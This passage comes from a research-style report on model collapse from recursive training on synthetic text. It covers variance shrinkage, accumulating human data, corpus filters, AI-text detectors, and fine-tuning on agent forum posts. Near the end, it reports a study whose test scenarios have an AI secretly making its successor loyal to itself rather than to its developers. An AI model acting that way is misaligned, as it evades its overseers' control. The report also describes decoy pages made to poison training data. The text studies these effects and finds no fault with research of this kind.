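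If the process runs long enough, one word fills the whole corpus. Each word's chance of being the last one left equals its original share of the corpus. With a million words per generation, reaching that point would take on the order of a million generations, so only the early losses matter in practice.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested this calculation on trigram models, which use counts to predict each word from the two before it. The first model trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each later one trained on the same amount of its predecessor's output. After 12 generations, the training text contained only 20% as many different rare words (those outside the 1,000 most frequent) as at the start. A simulation that only redrew words at random, in proportion to their previous frequencies, also gave 20%. For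 *Moby-Dick*, both figures were 18%. Chance omissions therefore explain nearly all the loss in these simple models.

### A bell curve that narrows and drifts

The same process affects quantities such as heights or prices. Suppose a model fits a bell curve, or Gaussian, to *n* numbers and draws *n* new ones, and the next model fits a curve to those. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, chooses the curve that makes the observed numbers most probable. It estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Because that mean is closer to the sample's points than the true mean is, the estimate comes out slightly too low on average:

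average new variance = (1 − 1/*n*) × old variance.

If *n* is 100, an average of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the variance remains after 100 generations. Most runs retain less, because a few runs with unusually high variance pull up the average. In about half of the runs, less than 13% remains.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the bias in each variance estimate, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks towards zero. This happens because random changes multiply from one generation to the next. A 50% rise and a 50% fall average to no change, but applying one after the other leaves 75% of the original.

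The mean drifts at the same time. A sample's mean typically misses the true mean by the standard deviation divided by √*n*, which is a tenth of a standard deviation if *n* is 100. The next model starts from the shifted mean and adds its own error, so the mean takes a random walk with nothing to pull it back. The steps get smaller as the variance shrinks, so the mean eventually settles, usually away from its original value. In the example, it is typically about 0.8 original standard deviations from its starting point after 100 generations. The last model produces a narrow range of values around the wrong centre, and nobody could detect the error from its data alone.

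Shumailov and colleagues also prove that the average distance between the model's distribution and the original grows without limit. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) shows that the distance in any single run still settles at a finite value, with probability 1. The average keeps growing because increasingly rare runs drift extremely far. Ott also finds that the variance need not vanish if the sample size grows fast enough. If each generation drew twice as many numbers as the last, starting from 100, maximum likelihood would preserve about 98% of the variance on average, however many generations followed.

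### Errors that more data can't fix

Larger samples don't help if a model can't represent the data. If the original numbers form two separate clusters and the model can only fit a single bell curve, much of its output will fall in the gap between the clusters, where there was little or no data. Without other errors, this damage happens only once, because the next model can represent a single bell curve exactly.

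Errors in training or generation can add damage each time a model is trained on another model's output. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, analysed models that create images by removing random noise step by step. These models usually stop just before the end because the last steps are numerically unstable. Even with unlimited data and perfect learning, a little noise remains in the output, and the next model learns to reproduce it. As this repeats, fine structure disappears before coarse structure.

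For example, suppose the data has two peaks, at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If every round shrinks the values by 5% and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.31, the formula from Khelifa and colleagues implies that the peaks merge in the 16th round. Real image models leave much less noise, so merging would take many more rounds.

### The 2024 experiment on a language model

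Shumailov and colleagues' paper, which appeared in *Nature*, made model collapse widely known. Its language-model experiment measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A perplexity of 34 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely words. Lower is better.

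The researchers used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning lowered the model's perplexity on these articles from 115 to 34. The fine-tuned model then went through the training articles in blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote a 64-token continuation of each block. It used beam search, which follows the five most probable continuations in parallel and outputs the most probable one. The next model was trained on these continuations, and the researchers repeated the process through generation 9.

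The paper says that models trained without the original data lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" of performance. The model trained on real articles scored 34, so this probably means that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, to between 54 and 62. Whichever reading is correct, the later models still predicted Wikipedia far better than the original model did before fine-tuning.

The text itself deteriorated more visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, generation 0 wrote about architecture, with some factual errors. Generation 5 produced a long list of languages, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repeated phrases didn't help, and perplexity doubled. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced, so they were losing the rare parts of human writing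 while adding rare errors of their own.

In another version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance declined only slightly. But these models made ten passes through their training data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original data. The main version also retained some human influence, because the prompts always came from the original articles.

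Le repeated the experiment without human prompts and with ordinary random sampling instead of beam search. Over ten generations, perplexity rose from 47 to 102, and the training text kept 59% of its rare words, compared with the 33% predicted by the counting calculation. Le suggests that more words survived probably because each generation started again from the same pretrained model, which could still produce many of the missing words. A model trained only on synthetic text from the start could not restore them this way.

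### Sampling that favours likely words

Many systems deliberately choose likely words more often than the model's probabilities suggest, because this makes text more coherent. One common setting, the temperature τ, changes each probability *p* to

*p*^(1/τ) / (sum of *p*^(1/τ) over all words).

Sampling at a temperature of 1 leaves a model's word probabilities unchanged. At 0.9, a word with a 10% chance, whose only alternative has 90%, falls to 8.0%. If each new model learns the previous model's output frequencies perfectly and samples at the same temperature, the word falls to 2.4% after five generations and 0.2% after ten, even with unlimited data. Other sampling methods exclude unlikely words altogether.

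Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, compared such methods on two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. As in the *Nature* experiment, the models continued Wikipedia passages, and each generation trained on the previous one's continuations. The table shows perplexity on human text at generations 0 and 9:

| How the model picks words | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
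|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest word | 29 → 83 | 13 → 90 |
| Beam search | 29 → 78 | 13 → 89 |
| Random, temperature 0.9 | 29 → 45 | 13 → 24 |
| Random, from the 50 likeliest words | 29 → 48 | 13 → 19 |
| Random, from the likeliest words that make up 95% of the probability | 29 → 49 | 13 → 22 |
| Random, unmodified probabilities | 29 → 59 | 13 → 15 |

Beam search, which Shumailov and colleagues used in their *Nature* experiment, was among the most damaging methods. Drayson and colleagues note that systems rarely use it for open-ended writing, so ordinary chatbot text would probably cause collapse more slowly than the experiment suggests.

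However, sampling from the unmodified probabilities isn't always safest. It barely harmed SmolLM2 but gave GPT-2 the highest perplexity of the four random methods. GPT-2's text stayed varied but no longer resembled human writing, probably because sampling produced many unlikely words that made no sense.

Selecting likely text after a model has written it can be even more damaging. When Le kept only the half of OPT-125m's output that the model rated most probable, the training text retained 5% of its rare words after ten generations. Keeping a random half preserved 57%.

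### Why average scores can hide the loss

In Drayson and colleagues' comparison, GPT-2 ended with the lowest perplexity when its text was generated at a temperature of 0.9, but that text was more repetitive than the text from the other three random sampling methods. Its diversity score, which falls as a text repeats more phrases, dropped from 88 to 25, compared with 89 for human text.

Perplexity can hide such losses because it averages over all the words in a text, most of which are common. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 20 and then gives the rarest 1% of those words only a tenth of their former probability. The average of −log *p* rises by 0.01 × ln 10, or 0.023, which raises perplexity only to 20.5. If the probabilities it gives to the other 99% also improve by just 3%, perplexity falls to 19.9, a better score than the original 20.

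Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, saw this kind of early improvement when training GPT-2 repeatedly on its own output. In two generations, perplexity on WikiText-2 improved from 30.9 to 23.0, while entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its predictions over different words, fell from 3.48 to 2.64. By generation 10, entropy had fallen to 0.78 and perplexity had risen to 208. The early fall in entropy doesn't prove that rare content was already disappearing, because a model that is still learning its task also becomes more certain. But someone tracking only perplexity would have seen no problem for the first two generations.

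A model could likewise lose a local historical fact, or a dialect used in one text in a thousand, with almost no change in its average score. A view that appears in 10% of texts is unlikely to vanish by chance, but sampling that favours likely words could make it rarer, just as it does a word with a 10% probability. Shumailov and colleagues warn that rare events often matter to marginalised groups. The experiments here measured words and phrases, so applying their results to dialects and opinions is an inference.

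### Old human text is still available

The assumption that each generation's output replaces all earlier data is unrealistic for the web, where pages from before chatbots remain online and in Common Crawl's archive. Developers also keep their own copies. A new model can therefore train on old human text as well as new machine text, and experiments that keep the old data show much less decline or none.

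In Shumailov and colleagues' proofs, each model trains only on the previous generation's output. The same is true of their main experiment, apart from the prompts. Their diagram instead shows new data being added to old data, which they say happens on the internet. Their results therefore show what would happen without the older data, and they don't predict what will happen to models that train on the whole web.

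An archive also can't help with subjects newer than its contents. If a law changes next year and nearly every page about the change is a machine-written summary of other machine-written pages, training data on that subject could come close to full replacement, even if all the older human text survives.

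## When human data and selection prevent model collapse

Models can avoid collapse if developers add synthetic text to the original human data instead of replacing it. But to keep improving, models need new information, either from fresh human data or from a check that separates good output from bad.

### Why keeping old data limits the damage

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two ways of handling data. Under replacement, each model trains only on its predecessor's output. Under accumulation, it trains on the original data plus the output of every earlier model. For linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, they compared the average squared error after *n* generations with the error after one:

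- Under replacement, it is *n* times as large.
- Under accumulation, it is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*² times as large. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

The same sum appears in the simpler task of estimating an average. Suppose every round adds a batch of the same size, and the estimate is the average of all the data so far. The first batch is human. Each later batch comes from the latest model, so its average is the current estimate *m* plus a random error *e*. When the *i*-th batch arrives, the previous *i* − 1 batches already average *m*, so

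new estimate = ((*i* − 1) × *m* + (*m* + *e*)) / *i* = *m* + *e*/*i*.

The new batch is only 1/*i* of the data, so an error of *e* in it moves the estimate by only *e*/*i*. Variance scales with the square of the error, so the batch adds only 1/*i*² of its variance. If each new batch instead replaces the earlier data, it makes up the whole dataset and adds its full variance every time.

Having more data accounts for only part of the benefit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe a variant in which each model trains on as much data as under accumulation, but all of it comes from the latest model. The error then grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no upper limit, although it reaches only 5.2 after 100 generations.

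They also trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The error on unseen stories rose under replacement but stayed level or fell under accumulation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories, so the "real" data that protected these models was also synthetic, and it helped because it stayed in the training set.

Accumulation worked less well for models that generate pictures of faces. Their error still rose slowly, and later models stopped producing details such as glasses.

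Accumulation also doesn't make the synthetic data useful. In the averaging example, using only the first human batch would give an error variance of 1 instead of 1.64, as Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Synthetic Data*. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) warns that accumulation can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone.

### When accumulation still fails

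Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, studied accumulation for models trained by maximum likelihood. They proved that a model can stay accurate even as the human share of its data shrinks towards zero, under these main conditions:

- A small change in the model's parameters changes its probabilities only slightly and smoothly.
- The data contain enough information to determine the parameters.
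- Every model in the family can produce the same set of outputs.
- Each batch is large enough, though the required size grows only very slowly with the number of rounds.

They also constructed cases where accumulation fails immediately. In one, the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The models can also put some probability between 2 and 3, and the more they put there, the more sharply they can concentrate part of it in a narrow spike. After training on *n* human data points, the first model is almost perfect, but it gives the region between 2 and 3 a probability of about 1/(4*n*). A batch of *n* synthetic points then has roughly a one-in-five chance of including a point from that region. If it does, the second model can fit its data far better by placing a spike on that point. It then assigns substantial probability to a region with no real data, even though all the human data are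 still in the training set.

Barzilai and Shamir call these constructions artificial and attribute the failure to a lack of smoothness, meaning that a tiny change in the parameters transforms the model. They expect, but do not prove, that neural networks meet their conditions at least approximately.

A more practical limitation is that the proof assumes each model's output is an unaltered random sample. Many systems favour likely words, which pushes every synthetic batch in the same direction. In the averaging example, if each synthetic batch is off by *b* in the same direction, the estimate shifts by

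*b* × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*).

Unlike the sum of squares, this sum has no upper limit. After 100 rounds the shift is about 4.2*b*, compared with 99*b* under replacement. Keeping old data therefore greatly slows a systematic drift but doesn't stop it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw no harm from accumulation when they sampled at the low temperature of 0.3, but a short experiment could easily miss such a slow effect.

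### Fresh human data in every round

Now suppose developers discard old data, but a share *a* of each round is fresh human data. The new estimate combines *a* parts truth with 1 − *a* parts old estimate, plus new noise. If *V* is the error variance in multiples of one round's noise, then

next *V* = (1 − *a*)² × *V* + 1,

which settles at

*V* = 1 / (1 − (1 − *a*)²).

The variance settles at about 1.3 if half of each round's data is human, 5.3 if a tenth is, and 50 if a hundredth is. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) derived the same formula for linear regression.

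Developers can also add fresh human data and keep everything from earlier rounds. Amin and colleagues give an exact formula for the variance in this case. The table compares the two policies, again in multiples of one round's noise and with an entirely human first round:

| Human share of each later round | Latest round only, after 10 rounds | After 100 | All rounds kept, after 10 rounds | After 100 |
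|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.33 | 0.056 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

When the data from every round is kept, any steady supply of human data eventually brings the error towards zero, but a small supply does so very slowly. If more than half of each round is human data, the variance falls in proportion to 1/*t* after *t* rounds, the same rate as with purely human data. If the human fraction *a* is below half, the variance falls in proportion to 1/*t*^(2*a*). With a tenth human data, the total number of rounds must grow 32-fold to halve the variance.

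*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) extended this result to many kinds of generative model. If a model's error falls like 1/*t*^*p* when it is trained on purely human data, its error with a human share *a* falls at least as fast as the slower of 1/*t*^*a* and 1/*t*^*p*, apart from a logarithmic factor when *a* equals *p*. For averages, *p* is one half, which agrees with Amin and colleagues' threshold. If the human data are biased, the models converge on the biased version.

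Classifiers can do worse. Amin and colleagues prove that if a learner always picks the rule that best fits all its labels, its error can stop falling once more than half of the new labels come from the previous model. Where that model is wrong, most new labels repeat its mistake, so the best-fitting rule does too. Other algorithms can find the right rule whatever share of the new labels comes from the previous model, but the proof doesn't account for how much computing they need.

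This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' result, because they assume that a model reproduces the proportions in its data. Such a model passes on correct labels even when they are in the minority, and fresh human data adds to them in the next round. A learner that always gives the majority answer would discard them. Chatbots that favour likely words fall between the two. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly cover likelihood-based training, which is how developers normally pretrain language models.

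Their experiment suggests that the result may apply to language models anyway. They fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters for 50 rounds, using about a million tokens of text per round. With no human text, the model's output lost almost all its variety. With 10% fresh Wikipedia text, the output stayed varied, and the model kept getting better at predicting unseen articles. They didn't train a model on the human text alone, so the synthetic text may have helped or merely done no harm. Each round also continued training the previous round's model, which let it retain what it had learned from earlier human text.

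### Why one analysis asks for far more human data

In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) argue that an earlier guarantee relied on a misleading measure of distance. Suppose one model uses only the first half of a vocabulary of *n* words and another uses only the second half, each choosing among its words with equal probability. The models have no words in common, but the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between their word probabilities is 2/√*n*, or about 0.009 for 50,000 words. A model guaranteed to stay within a small Euclidean distance of human text may therefore still differ greatly from it.

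They use the Fisher–Rao distance instead:

distance = arccos(Σᵢ √(*p*ᵢ × *q*ᵢ)),

where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the probabilities the two models give to word *i*. It is 0 for identical models and π/2 for models with no words in common, however large the vocabulary. By this measure, the ratio of human to synthetic data must grow slightly faster than *n*^2.5 to guarantee an error that shrinks like 1/*n*. The Euclidean analysis had suggested that a ratio growing like *n* was enough. For 1,000 possible outputs, *n*^2.5 is about 32 million.

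Such ratios are sufficient for stability, but Marchi and colleagues don't show that they are necessary. If models learn perfectly and sample without altering their probabilities, the paper's equation converges to the human distribution with any steady supply of human data. Meeting the theorem's condition would still take more than 20,000 human items for each synthetic one if the rarest output had a probability of 1%.

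The results of Amin, Wang and their colleagues are therefore better guides to how little human data might be enough. But Marchi and colleagues analyse a case those results leave out, in which models favour likely outputs. The models then settle near a distribution that differs somewhat from the human one, and more human data brings the two closer.

### The dispute over "strong model collapse"

Dohmatob and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion about mixed data. In their main regression model, the synthetic data come from a source that is wrong by a fixed amount, however much data it supplies. If a share *s* of the training data comes from this source, the error is approximately

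ordinary error + *s*² × *c*²,

where *c*² measures how far the source is from the truth. More data reduces the ordinary error, but the total can't fall below *s*²*c*². Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse and stress that even 1% of synthetic data can cause it.

The floor can be very low, however. With 1% synthetic data, the floor is a ten-thousandth of *c*². If *c*² equals the noise variance of the real data, the floor equals the ordinary error at 10,000 examples per parameter with 1% synthetic data, and at four examples per parameter with 50%.

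In tests with small GPT-2 models, synthetic stories slowed the gains from more training data. The researchers expected performance to plateau at larger scales, as they had seen in image recognition.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that much of this dispute comes from different meanings of "collapse". They found eight definitions in 28 papers. Several of them give different verdicts on the same result, accumulation without any new human data:

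| What counts as collapse | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The error grows without limit | No collapse, because the variance stays below 1.64 |
| The model is worse than one trained on human data alone | Collapse, because the variance is 1.64 instead of 1 |
| More data no longer helps | Collapse, because 100 rounds are no better than 10 |
| Rare content disappears | Possible, as with the glasses in the face pictures |

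One image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. The team that trained it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the plateau as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object that the most alarming results assume unrealistic conditions, such as discarding all old human data. Developers are also improving their filters, and newer models write better synthetic text. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, better text means a smaller *c*² and a lower floor on error. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore expect models to lose some rare content, but they don't expect error to rise catastrophically or without limit. They are uncertain how synthetic data will change the benefit of larger training sets. For developers who keep their old human data, this forecast is more convincing than the alarming ones, but it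 still implies that models may fail people who need rare information.

### Checking output against something outside the model

Selecting from a model's output can add information if the selection depends on facts the model doesn't know. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of programming problems, and a test accepts 95% of correct programs and 1% of wrong ones. Among the accepted programs, the correct share is

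0.30 × 0.95 / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.01) = 97.6%.

The next model can then train on data far more accurate than its predecessor's output. If the test instead accepted half of the wrong programs, only 45% of the accepted programs would be correct. Barzilai and Shamir cite three studies showing that even minimal feedback from the real world can greatly reduce the risk of collapse.

Selection works well for code and mathematical proofs because a computer can check them easily, and the result doesn't depend on how convincing they look. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses the theorem its author intended. Tests of code are weaker, since a program can pass them and still fail on other inputs. An essay on local history has no comparable check, and a model judging it may share the writer's mistakes. Marchi and colleagues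 warn that curation requires a lot of computing and depends heavily on the quality of the verifier.

Even a perfect verifier can make the training data less diverse. Suppose a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 1%. After 100 attempts at each, about 99% of the correct solutions are for the easier problem. Developers can correct this imbalance by keeping the same number of solutions per problem, but the data will still lack any method the model never tried.

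A filter can also do harm if it learns from the same loop it is supposed to correct. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied a step that decides which variables a model may use. Their data contained 71 observations, each with 4,088 gene-expression measurements. Over several generations, a model relabelled the data, and they used its labels to choose which measurements to keep. The chosen measurements drifted away from those selected with real labels. Predictions became worse even when the final model trained on real labels, because it could no longer use the discarded measurements.

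Keeping all earlier labels helped only if the useful measurements still ranked above the others in the combined data. A text filter trained on models' judgements could similarly discard useful pages before training begins, although Zhang and Chen didn't test text.

### Why choosing by popularity narrows the output

Popularity is a much weaker filter because it measures what an audience likes. Suppose a model writes in two styles equally often, and readers prefer the first in 60% of comparisons. Each round, developers take random pairs of texts, keep the one readers prefer, and train the next model on the winners. If the first style has a share *x*, its next share is

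*x*² + 2*x*(1 − *x*) × 0.6.

The first term covers pairs in which both texts have that style, and the second covers mixed pairs that it wins. The style's share rises from 50% to 55% after one round and 89% after ten. A style that starts at 1% and wins 40% of its comparisons falls to about 0.1% after ten rounds. This happens even when the two styles are equally accurate, and larger samples don't prevent it. El and Zou used one round of this kind of selection when they trained models on the drafts a simulated audience preferred.

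Votes can still carry outside information. A programmer who upvotes an answer after running the code has partly verified it. An agent that upvotes a post because it likes the wording adds only its own taste, and models from different developers appear to share much of that taste. A forum where agents vote for one another's posts could therefore collect many votes with very little verification behind them.

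### Synthetic data made on purpose

Developers also train models on synthetic data deliberately, often with good results. In TinyStories, an early example, models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to write simple but coherent English from stories written by much larger models. Wang and colleagues point to machines that learn in computer simulations and then work in the real world with little or no further training. Those simulations contain information about physics from outside the model being trained.

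*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, using more than 1,000 language models trained for the study. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training only on rephrased pages was no faster than training on ordinary web text, and training only on machine-written textbooks gave notably worse results on many kinds of text. Rephrased pages retain information from the human originals, which may be why they worked better in mixtures than textbooks that models wrote from scratch.

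Developers who make synthetic data on purpose can choose the source texts, check the results and control how much of the training data is synthetic. They have much less control over agents' posts that arrive in a web crawl. Amin and colleagues assume that developers can't tell such text from human writing and so can't simply leave it out.

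## What agent-written text does to future training corpora

An agent's post can influence a future model only if a crawler stores it, the developer's filters keep it, and the developer trains on it. Public filters mainly check the form of a page, so they let through well-formatted machine text whether or not it is true. When researchers trained a model on Moltbook posts, its truthfulness fell about as much as it did after training on Reddit posts.

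### From the forum to the crawl

Anyone can copy Moltbook's posts. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the site's first twelve days, gathered without logging in. That collection is public, as is the one by Zerhoudi and colleagues.

Crawlers miss many pages, often for ordinary technical reasons. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced pages that site owners generate as decoys for AI crawlers. Some decoys form a "tarpit", an endless series of linked pages that wastes a crawler's time. Others contain deliberate errors meant to spoil a model's training. The researchers checked eight public addresses and found that Common Crawl had stored 564 different decoy documents from three of them between January and June 2026. Of the other five, one blocked AI crawlers, one returned only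 a "too many requests" error, and one assembled its pages in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl stored them without their text. Forum operators make similar choices, which can affect whether agents' posts enter an archive.

Agents on Moltbook often link to the forum itself. In the posts that Brach and colleagues collected, Moltbook was the most common destination, with 13,352 links, while the software site GitHub had 4,674. The researchers warn that such links could draw more of the forum into future crawls.

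### What filters remove

A typical filter extracts the main text of each page, identifies its language, applies rules about its form and removes near-duplicates. One common rule requires most words to contain a letter, and another drops lines that don't end in punctuation. Some filters add a classifier that scores a page's quality.

Zhang and colleagues reproduced the filters behind three public training sets and measured how much text passed:

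| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Archived pages from the tarpit Nepenthes | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Text with deliberate errors from the service Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The raw pages did badly partly because only 28% of them were in English. Even so, the filters don't separate genuine text from decoys. Most of the Poison Fountain text they removed failed the rule about words containing letters, and that rule removed genuine documentation even more often.

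The researchers also found a decoy in FineWeb itself. Nepenthes generates its pages by stringing words together according to how often they follow one another. Common Crawl had captured 53 of these pages in 2025, early enough for FineWeb to include them. The researchers searched the FineWeb documents from two crawls, which had captured 36 of the 53, and found one page, with a sentence about "the Red Sox against the Dutch". This is consistent with the 3.0% pass rate, which predicts about one.

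The low pass rate depends on Nepenthes' page format. Archived pages from another tarpit, built by a blogger, passed FineWeb's filter 69.1% of the time. When the researchers recreated that format with new random text, 91.9% of pages passed. Without the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, only 16.4% passed, although the text was equally meaningless.

Code filters were no better at finding errors. Three annotators found fabricated facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of a sample of Poison Fountain's code. A public code filter passed 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the sampled code that passed, 65.2% was defective.

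None of these decoys is an agent's post, so the pass rates don't apply to Moltbook. Duplicate removal would probably delete much of the forum's repeated text, and rules about form would delete many of its token claims. Posts in ordinary language are fluent and punctuated, so they would probably pass about as often as people's posts on a similar forum.

### Finding synthetic text in a corpus

Developers could also run a detector over the corpus and delete what it flags. The error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured for Pangram's open detector allow a rough estimate of the result. This calculation uses their estimates of machine text in August 2026 and assumes that the detector catches 72% of it on both kinds of page:

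| Out of 100 pages | English only | English and another language |
|---|---|---|
| Machine text deleted | 23.6 | 14.5 |
| Machine text kept | 9.2 | 5.7 |
| Human text deleted | 3.0 | 22.7 |
| Human text kept | 64.2 | 57.1 |

Filtering would reduce the machine-written share of English pages from 33% to about 13% while removing little human text. Among pages that mix English with another language, it would remove more human-written pages than machine-written ones.

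Visokay and colleagues also tested a better detector, Pangram's commercial one, which flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022. Their figures imply that it caught about 87% of machine text in the English benchmark. In other languages it caught 71%, while the open detector caught 36%. But Pangram charges by the word, and a typical crawl contains about 1.6 billion pages with enough text to check.

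AI-text detectors can fail badly in languages their developers neglected. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested public detectors on Kazakh, and one flagged 28 of 33 sound passages written by people. Filtering a training corpus with that detector would remove most human writing of that kind, in a language that already has far less text online than English.

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring batches of documents, instead of single pages, by how far their vocabulary, rare phrases and predictability differ from those of text written before chatbots. The evidence is still too weak to recommend this method. In a test with 37 batches, the contaminated text did no measurable harm to the trained model, so deleting it brought no benefit. Deleting three-quarters of the batches also removed some of the facts the model was supposed to learn. Without a graphics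 processor, the predictability check took at least 3,674 processor hours per billion tokens, though better hardware would cut this considerably.

### What training on Moltbook posts did to one model

Brach and colleagues tested the last step by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter chat model, on the titles and texts of their 232,000 posts. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter's rank determines how many independent directions of change it can learn. They trained at three strengths, using rank 64 with one pass through the data, rank 128 with two passes, and rank 256 with three. As a control, they repeated all three runs on the same number of Reddit posts.

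The test of truthfulness was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. The model had to pick the one true answer from several options. To measure alignment, another model, DeepSeek-3.2, scored free-form answers from 1 to 100 for how well they matched human interests.

| Training | Truthfulness | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.366 | 93.1 |
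| Moltbook, low | 0.231 | 90.6 |
| Moltbook, medium | 0.212 | 80.0 |
| Moltbook, high | 0.187 | 92.5 |
| Reddit, low | 0.209 | 92.5 |
| Reddit, medium | 0.213 | 75.0 |
| Reddit, high | 0.214 | 86.9 |

The strongest training on Moltbook posts nearly halved the truthfulness score, from 0.366 to 0.187. Training on Reddit posts, the control, reduced it to about 0.21 at every strength, so the drop isn't good evidence that agents' writing is especially harmful. The remaining gap of 0.027 could easily be due to chance on a test of 817 questions. Alignment scores didn't fall steadily with more training, and the two lowest have error margins of more than 15 points.

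The control therefore shows that agent authorship doesn't explain the whole fall, but not that the two sources are equally harmful. TruthfulQA questions typically have four or five options, so guessing would score roughly 0.20 to 0.25, and all six trained models scored close to that. With scores that near to guessing for both sources, the test can hardly show which is worse. The Reddit collection dates from 2025 and may also contain machine-written posts.

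It is also unclear whether the problem is specific to social media posts. Training a chat model on any unstructured text might make it answer questions less carefully. A second control, trained on encyclopedia articles for example, would help separate these explanations.

Brach and colleagues took a finished chat model and trained it on nothing but posts. A developer building a new model would include such posts as a tiny part of a huge corpus, and would train the model to answer questions afterwards. The experiment also used only one base model, one truthfulness test and posts from Moltbook's first twelve days. It can't show what a small share of agents' posts does in pretraining, or whether the damage accumulates over several generations of models.

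Brach and colleagues found that agents had publicly posted passwords, access keys for online services and recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets. Their software masked credentials and personal details in 0.47% of text fields, but it detects them by their pattern and may miss some. A model trained on these posts can memorise such strings and repeat them to a stranger. The owner has to cancel the key or move the money, because deleting the post isn't enough.

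### Learning behaviour from text about AI

Agents write a great deal about being AI systems, and future models may learn from such text how an AI is expected to act. This risk is separate from model collapse, because a model can learn new behaviour even from a corpus that has kept all its rare words.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most material about AI removed. For two more, they added about 1% synthetic documents to the ordinary text. These documents described AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

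The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the current AI. The misalignment score is the share of scenarios in which the model picks the bad action.

| Training text | Scenarios used to write the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
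| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is large, and the model did equally well on scenarios that had no matching documents, so it wasn't just memorisation. The 45% is harder to interpret because random choice would score 50%, and the ordinary model may have been choosing almost at random. Bad examples raised the score by six points on the matching scenarios and not at all on the others.

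The researchers then trained all four models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about well-behaved AIs. The model that had read about badly behaved AIs also chose the bad action less often than the ordinary one. But when the researchers added bad examples only late in training, some of the harm lasted.

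The models were small and answered two-option questions, and the researchers trained each version only once. They didn't test whether the models would act badly as agents.

Moltbook probably contains too little text to have an effect this large through an ordinary web crawl. If the posts and comments up to October 2026 were as long as those in the first twelve days, they would total a little over a billion words. That is about 0.01% of a ten-trillion-word corpus, compared with 1% in the experiment. The risk would be greater if a developer used agents' posts late in training. When Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of good examples in a short final stage, they got most of the benefit of adding ten times as many throughout training.

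### Traits that pass through unrelated data

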